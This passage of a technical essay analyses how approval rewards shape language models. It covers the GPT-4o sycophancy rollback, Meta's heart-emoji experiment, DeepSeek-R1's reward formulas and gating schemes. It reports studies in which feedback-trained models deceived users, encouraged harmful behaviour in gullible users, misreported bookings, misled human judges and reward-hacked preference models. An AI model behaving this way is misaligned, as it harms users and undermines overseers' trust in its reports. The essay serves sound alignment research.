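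Chu's own results also suggest that the approval bonus is not neutral. The main experiments use GRPO, a learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to the same prompt (here, eight) and learns from how each compares with the group's average. A constant bonus would therefore cancel out and have no effect. With MeRLa, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 84.3% to 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, and from 44.5% to 53.4% on a mathematics test. If the bonus caused those gains, it did so by favouring some answers over others.

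That may well have been an improvement. The reward Chu set out to protect was itself a preference model's score, and a policy that is optimal for an imperfect preference model isn't necessarily worth preserving. But the paper argues that the bonus can't make performance worse, because it preserves the optimal policy, and that argument fails. A designer would have to measure whether this bonus helps on another task.

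## The GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Among other changes, the update added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, which describe in unusual detail how a company added an approval reward to a product that 500 million people used every week.

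### A new signal among several

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its models. A model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own answers, and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the trained model's behaviour depends on the signals and their weights.

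The April update added the thumbs ratings to this mix. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked like an improvement. The company says that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new reward signal can weaken the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same, as approval did in the short-story example. OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If that happened here, the model learned the reward it was given, and flattery was sometimes the best answer under that reward.

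OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. In *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, Tangermann describes a user who asked whether it was right to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, "just revealing". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI itself listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the model's behaviours. This sycophancy is broader than endorsing a false belief, and closer to the definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

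Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### Tests that measured the same approval

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could stop a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

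The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so good ratings showed that the training had worked, whether or not the answers had become worse. The mountain-car agents at γ = 1 would also have passed a test like this, since they collected more predicted approval than the agents that drove well. To find out whether the goal had changed, OpenAI needed a measure that was not part of the new reward, such as how often the model endorsed a false claim. The expert testers' impressions were the closest it had to such a measure.

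Reports differ on how clear those impressions were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. By this account, the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. If that is right, OpenAI was warned about the sycophancy and gave more weight to the usage figures.

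### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no ablation, which would have meant retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two. It also didn't publish the weights or say what the primary reward signal was. That signal may itself have been a preference model, in which case one form of approval displaced another.

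It isn't clear how new the thumbs ratings were. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI mentions them as something its models already learned from, and blames the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. The Decoder adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems, so the update may have strengthened an existing tendency.

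Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question and counting how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The profile raised this rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These models had received no new training, so a change to memory could have added to the sycophancy in April without any change in the reward.

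Most of the remedies OpenAI announced were meant to catch such a model before release. It promised to add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, take hands-on testing more seriously, and in some cases try models on volunteers first. Its plans for training were vaguer. It said it would steer models away from sycophancy and revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though measuring it would give people time to discover that some advice was bad. Experts whom Fortune (2025) consulted saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, and thought that solving it would take deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

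### Changing only the weight on approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that was close to the ablation OpenAI didn't publish. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' approval, measured by the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which ones would. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

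| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful. They also contained more goodbyes, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart in the training data. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

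Anyone choosing between these models by the number of hearts they received would have picked the one with the weight of 0.3. Its drawbacks showed up in the separate helpfulness score and in the conversations the researchers read.

The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of moving the optimum, because each reward applied to its own set of prompts. A higher weight on hearts therefore also meant less training for helpfulness. Han and colleagues studied tone rather than agreement with false claims, but they found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so it would have done little to discourage pleasing falsehoods.

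### Training on thumbs ratings alone

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs ratings as a model's only reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations.

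The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. The other two covered advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, and political questions from users with strong views. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant told users that their booking had gone through.

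Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with only a minority of gullible users. The model could infer which users were gullible from background information in the prompt. When 2% of users were gullible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

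The formula for the optimum predicts this, because each prompt has its own best answer. Once the prompt reveals what kind of person is writing, the ratings of the other 98% don't affect that answer. The change is also hard to detect because it affects so few users. Even if a model went from never misleading the gullible users to always misleading them, the average over all users would move by only 2 percentage points. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as before training.

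The remedies the researchers tried worked only in part. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Removing conversations that another language model flagged as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

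The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that real people would not always rate this way. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real users give them.

### Checking answers under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had real people judge a model's answers on two tasks. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.) On one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. On the other, it wrote a program. The researchers, who knew the right answers, hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid the judges more for correct verdicts.

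For the reading task, the researchers tried two preference models. One was trained to imitate the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They had too little data to train a preference model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

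| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judges | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three cases. The judges approved more outputs because the wrong ones had become more convincing. In the first row, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. The reading model had learned to invent plausible statistics and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

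The judges spent slightly more time on programs after the model's training than before, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The misleading answers therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. With more time the judges would presumably have caught more errors, but a ChatGPT user who rates an answer has no particular reason to check it.

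### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Results from 2026 are more mixed than the GPT-4o incident suggests, though current preference models do often side with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice and factual questions that they could judge correctly, adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. They then favoured the wrong answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

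Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Independent raters would weaken the effect, since they often would not share the mistaken belief.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who ran the experiment with user profiles, looked for such a bias in three public sets of human comparisons. Overall, people only weakly preferred the more agreeable answer, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the sets differed sharply. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but less often by 2.3 points in Community Alignment,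 which samples raters across five countries. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture, although the two sets differ in many other ways.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy arises before preference training. They used three benchmarks to measure it after every training stage in three families of open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the biggest late increases, 11.7 points on questions of opinion, came in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct results.

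These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from fixed sets of comparisons instead of live ratings. A sizable part of their example answers came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human approval, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Part of the disagreement comes from lumping different behaviours together. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from before fine-tuning to release. When the question contained somebody's wrong guess, every version leaned towards it, including those that had only learned to predict text. Giving up a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent in those early versions but present in every version with later training. All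 the questions were multiple choice, so the study did not cover unprompted praise, which many ChatGPT users had complained about.

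## DeepSeek-R1 and the late addition of a preference reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward formulas and the number of training steps for the language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI never published how it weighted the different rewards used to train GPT-4o. In the last stage of R1's training, the model earned rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code throughout, but a preference model's score counted only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek had found that the model learned to exploit this score when trained on it for longer.

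### Which questions got which reward

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mainly on an *outcome reward*, which depends only on a check of the final result. A program compared the model's answer with the known one, or ran its code against tests. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

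DeepSeek-R1 was meant to fix these problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, gave it a first stage of reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 further examples, and then ran the final stage of 1,700 steps. The formula for that stage is

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The formula covers a batch of questions, and no single question receives all three rewards. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the types of question.

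| Type of question | Number | Main source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the known answer |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Tests of the program |
| Science | 22,000 | Choice of the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of the answer |
| General requests | 66,000 | Preference model's score for the final answer |
| Safety | 12,000 | Safety model's score for the answer and the reasoning |

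DeepSeek never added the preference score to the reward for correctness on the same question, so the best answer to each mathematics question stayed the same. Training on preferences could still affect the model's mathematics, because the same network answers every question. For example, training it to write pleasing essays can change how it writes programs.

The approval in this case was also indirect. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers in place of people, and DeepSeek trained the preference model on 66,000 of these judgements. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek dropped the pairs that came out nearly equal. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the preference model would not learn to favour long ones.

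### A rising score and worse programs

Three years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured the underlying problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human judges with a large preference model and treated its score as the true one. After training smaller preference models on the large model's labels, they trained a language model to maximise a smaller model's score. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

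For reinforcement learning, the true score's change from the start closely followed the formula

true score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for a given preference model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(a/b), so the peak comes at 1/e, or 37%, of that distance. (Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.) Preference models that were larger or had learned from more comparisons led to higher true scores.

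A KL penalty didn't help in these experiments. It only made training settle sooner; at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate preference model, have the same problem and that the same formula fits them.

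DeepSeek saw this pattern in its own training. The supplement charts a run of about 700 steps that used the helpfulness score. As the score rose, the model solved a smaller share of programming problems from the competition site Codeforces on its first attempt. The chart's scale for that share runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about 8 percentage points. DeepSeek blames the drop on biases in the preference model. The supplement doesn't describe the mix of questions in this run or compare it with a run without the preference score, so some of the drop may have come from training on things other than code.

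The released model shows no such damage overall. These are its scores before and after the final stage:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (code) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The gains in code and mathematics could hide a loss after the preference score was added, because the first 1,300 steps didn't use it and the results table has no entry for step 1,300. The chat scores also warrant some caution, because DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the preference model learned from much the same kind of judgment that Arena-Hard later measured. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

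### What stopping early does

Stopping training early limits how far a model moves towards a new optimum, but the optimum has still changed. In the example of the short story with the weak ending, the candid answer had a task reward of 1.0 and an approval score of 0.2, and the flattering answer had 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose both answers start equally likely, and each training step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.01 × reward) before rescaling. The model trains for 1,300 steps on the task reward alone, and then the approval score is added to the reward with a weight of 1. The flattering answer then has the higher total reward, 1.50 against 1.20.

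| Step | Best answer under the current reward | How often the model is candid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | Candid | 99.5% |
| 1,700 | Flattering | 98.2% |
| 3,033 | Flattering | 50% |
| 4,300 | Flattering | 2.2% |

A test at step 1,700 would find almost nothing wrong. Yet the optimal policy has already switched from always candid to always flattering, and anyone who resumes training with the same reward will end up with a flatterer. (DeepSeek's own case is less direct, since approval and correctness applied to different questions.)

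The same arithmetic suggests why a KL penalty can resemble early stopping. After t steps on a single reward, this learner has multiplied each answer's probability by e^(0.01 × t × reward). The resulting policy is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 100/t, so a shorter run corresponds to a stronger penalty.

If the weight on the human reward fades during training, as in Knox and Stone's work, the original optimum is restored and further training moves the model towards it. DeepSeek instead added the preference score at the end, so further training on the same mix of rewards would have moved the model further from where the rule-based rewards had left it.

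DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, but a very weak one. In the first stage β was 0.001, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. In the story example with an approval weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by only 0.02, which meant nearly even odds at β = 0.2. At β = 0.001 the odds are e^20, or about 485 million to 1, in favour of flattery. (DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the exact figure would differ.)

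DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, because a fixed reference would have limited how far the model could change over a long run. Each replacement lets the model drift again, starting from the new reference. With an approval weight of 1 and β = 0.2, the story model is candid 18% of the time at its first optimum. If that trained model becomes the new reference and is trained to the optimum again, the rate falls to 5%, and another round lowers it to 1%. So the main safeguard in DeepSeek's final stage was probably the small number of steps.

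Choosing that number requires a measure of quality separate from the preference score. Codeforces provided one for programming, but essays and advice have no equivalent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward, and they call longer training on such tasks an open problem.

### A language reward that cost some accuracy

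The third part of DeepSeek's formula did apply to the same questions as the reward for correctness. To stop the model from switching languages, DeepSeek added to the reward the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. Computing this proportion only requires counting words, so no person or preference model scores the text, but DeepSeek added it for human readers.

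The count is never above 1, and a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1. A correct answer in mixed languages therefore always earns at least as much as a wrong one in a single language, other things being equal. That seems to protect accuracy, but a model can't simply decide to be correct. It can only choose a way of reasoning that succeeds some of the time. Suppose reasoning in mixed languages solves 60% of problems with 70% of the words in the target language, and reasoning in one language solves 55%. The average rewards are

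mixed languages: 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30

one language: 0.55 + 1.00 = 1.55

The less accurate way of reasoning has the higher total, so a model that maximises the total gives up 5 percentage points of accuracy.

DeepSeek tested how the language reward affects performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it for about 5,000 steps. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read.

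The language reward and GPT-4o's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably both changed which behaviour was optimal. DeepSeek knew what it was giving up because it had tested the language reward by itself and checked abilities the reward didn't measure, while OpenAI learned from its users what it had given up.

Alibaba's Qwen team accepted a similar trade-off. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench fell after the last two stages of training, which were meant to make the model more widely useful. One of those stages used supervised fine-tuning and the other used reinforcement learning with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task, so the drop can't be attributed to approval alone.

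### A comparison of rewards on the same questions

A model can train on a preference score without getting worse at mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been fine-tuned. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the reward. In one of the runs that mixed mathematics and chat, a verifier scored the mathematics and a preference model scored the chat, much as in DeepSeek-R1.

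| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | Code (MBPP) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, preference model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Half of each, verifier for mathematics and preference model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 |

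The model trained only on chat, without being scored against known answers, came within a point of the verifier-trained model on MATH500 but did worse on the harder AIME problems and on code. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may already detect some of what makes an answer correct.

These runs lasted only 60 rounds of answers, and the model still had a lot to learn. They probably stopped on the rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues described. DeepSeek-R1 had already had far more reasoning training when the preference score was added, so the score could improve it less and damage it more.

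In the mixed runs, scoring the mathematics half with a verifier instead of the preference model raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the chat score by 7.5. Yin and colleagues divided the preference scores by 20 in that run to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. This divisor also affects how much weight the chat answers get, and they don't report trying other values.

### Penalties written during training

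A newer approach leaves the preference score in place and penalises bad habits as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested it on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers along with their preference scores. It looks for flaws that are common among the high-scoring answers and can add one new penalty to a list. A third model then checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

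preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A habit still raises the total reward if it adds more than 0.5 to the preference score, so some habits become rarer without disappearing. The program drops a penalty from the list once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues tried this for 200 steps on two tasks that no program can check. In one, the model replied to patients as a counsellor, and the preference model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments. In the other, the model wrote short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, using conversations with simulated patients, scored from 1 to 6, for the counselling and a creative-writing test, scored from 0 to 100, for the stories.

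| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Preference score with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the preference score alone, quality peaked and then fell while the score kept rising. With the penalties, quality reached a higher peak and fell less, although the preference score ended up lower.

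Some of the habits look harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost all of the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward scored each answer separately, so it didn't discourage the model from repeating the same words across answers.

The habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the preference model didn't score. The story prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning texts that mentioned this forum by name rose from 1% to 59%. DeepSeek had scored only the final answer for helpfulness to interfere less with the reasoning, but this result suggests that scoring only the answer still affects the reasoning.

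A designer might instead repair the preference model. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a good counselling reply with one that showed a penalised habit. The new preference model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained the counsellor on it, quality again rose and then fell, but the habits were mostly different.

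Nearly all the evidence for the penalties comes from language models. The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the results, although two other models' ratings of the same conversations also indicated that the penalties helped. The method can't penalize a habit until it appears in several answers, and the habit can return once its penalty is gone. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45.

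## Letting approval rank only answers of equal correctness

DeepSeek-R1's training used a preference score on one set of questions and a reward for correctness on another. Two later designs apply both rewards to the same question, but use approval only to rank answers that the verifier scored equally. A wrong answer therefore always gets a lower reward than a right one, however pleasing it is. As with DeepSeek's language reward, the model's accuracy may still fall.

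### Approval multiplied by the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, wanted a model's reasoning to be well organised as well as correct. They had several open models attempt 64,000 problems and discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared the remaining solutions in pairs, judging whether the overall plan and the individual steps were sound and free of repetition. The researchers trained a preference model on 103,000 of these comparisons. Human experts checked 400 pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with 90% of the labels.

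During training, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A verifier gives each solution a mark r_v, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The preference model reads only the reasoning and gives it a score r_t, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = r_v × (1 − α + α × sigmoid(r_t))

With α = 0.2, a wrong solution earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its style. Engineers call this gating, because a wrong answer shuts off the approval. GRPO, the algorithm from the MeRLa experiments, then compares the solutions within the group:

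advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

It makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models this way for 300 steps each. The table gives average scores on five tests of science and general reasoning, then on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | Gated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
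| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.4 / 14.6 | 17.3 / 32.5 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.3 / 34.5 | 27.9 / 44.0 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.2 / 16.3 | 27.9 / 20.4 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

Gated approval improved on training with the verifier alone by 2 to 4 points. It also took about 11% more computing time on the 7B model, and the verifier-only run could have used that time for further training. The experiments did not include a model trained on the preference score alone.

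### An invariance proof with a potential left at the end

Gating does not always preserve the set of optimal policies, contrary to a theorem stated by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, a plain one with a style score of 0.1 and a polished one with a score of 0.9. The verifier gives both a reward of 1, so always writing the plain solution is optimal under that reward. The gated reward is 0.82 for the plain solution and 0.98 for the polished one, so always writing the plain solution is no longer optimal.

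The proof treats the bonus as potential-based shaping. Each unfinished solution has a potential equal to its style score if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. For a correct solution, the payments telescope to

γᵀ × style score of the finished solution − style score of the bare prompt

where T is the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues set the prompt's score to 0 and keep the other term as the bonus. This is the same fault as in MeRLa, since the finished solution should have a potential of zero. The bonus would then vanish, and the model would in effect be training on the verifier alone.

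The potential has a second fault. It depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which nobody can tell halfway through a solution, so it isn't a function of the current state.

A second theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on how much each training step improves the model, and this bound grows as the bonus varies more between solutions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the verifier rewards a tidy proof and a rambling one equally, while their preference model can score them differently. Because the bonus favors some solutions over others that the verifier scores equally, it can't be neutral.

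### Breaking ties and buying errors

If the model can answer every problem correctly with certainty, gating only breaks ties between optimal policies. The new optimal policies are the previously optimal ones with the best style, and none of them makes mistakes.

The claim fails when the model can't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose it has two ways of reasoning. The plain way is correct 95% of the time with a style score of 0.1, and the polished way is correct 90% of the time with a style score of 0.9. Their average rewards at α = 0.2 are

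plain: 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.779

polished: 0.90 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.882

Wrong answers still get no reward, but the model gets a higher average reward by giving up 5 points of accuracy. In this example, the plain way has the higher average reward only if α is below about 0.065.

A correct answer earns a reward between 1 − α and 1, so the way of reasoning that earns the most reward is at least 1 − α times as accurate as the most accurate one. The model can therefore lose at most a fifth of its accuracy at α = 0.2, and at most four fifths at α = 0.8.

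Zhang and colleagues tried three values of α on the 7B model. The mathematics average was 46.1 at 0.2, 45.7 at 0.5 and 43.8 at 0.8, compared with 44.0 for the verifier alone. A larger α may have let style make up for more errors, but a noisier reward could also have caused the decline.

At α = 0.2 accuracy rose, so answers with better style were probably also more often correct in these runs. Another experiment in the paper supports this. Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of the AIME 2024 competition problems with one attempt each, and 64.0% when the preference model picked the best-scoring of 16 attempts. The preference model's training data contained no wrong solutions, but its scores still helped to find correct ones.

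A gate that opens gradually can reward errors even in a single answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information and earned extra rewards for matters such as citing its evidence and keeping costs down. At first it collected them on wrong answers too. The repaired reward is

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × extras

where F1 measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the expected one. According to *What Broke & Why*, the agent can no longer improve the extras at the expense of correctness. That holds for an answer that is entirely wrong, since it earns nothing. But a perfect answer with no extras earns 1, while an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and extras of 1 earns 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 1.35. Extras above about 0.36 are enough to put the less accurate answer ahead.

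### HERO, which also ranks the wrong answers

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, present a method from Meta called HERO that gives approval a role among wrong answers as well. The model writes 8 or 16 answers to a problem, and a verifier sorts them into a correct group and a wrong group. A preference model scores all of them. The program then rescales the scores within each group:

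wrong answers: −b + 2b × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

correct answers: 1 − b + 2b × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest scores come from the answer's own group. Tao and colleagues set b to 0.05 when the verifier could easily check the training problems, and to 0.1 otherwise.

Suppose two correct answers have preference scores of 2 and 5, and two wrong ones have 4 and 7. If we added 1 to the scores of the correct answers, a wrong answer would still rank first, 7 to 6. HERO gives the correct answers 0.95 and 1.05 and the wrong ones −0.05 and 0.05. It then gives more weight to problems on which the preference scores vary widely.

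Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems at a time. On the easy-to-check tests, a program could compare the model's final answer with the known one. On the others, GPT-4o judged whether they matched.

| Training problems | Tests | Preference model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
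| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

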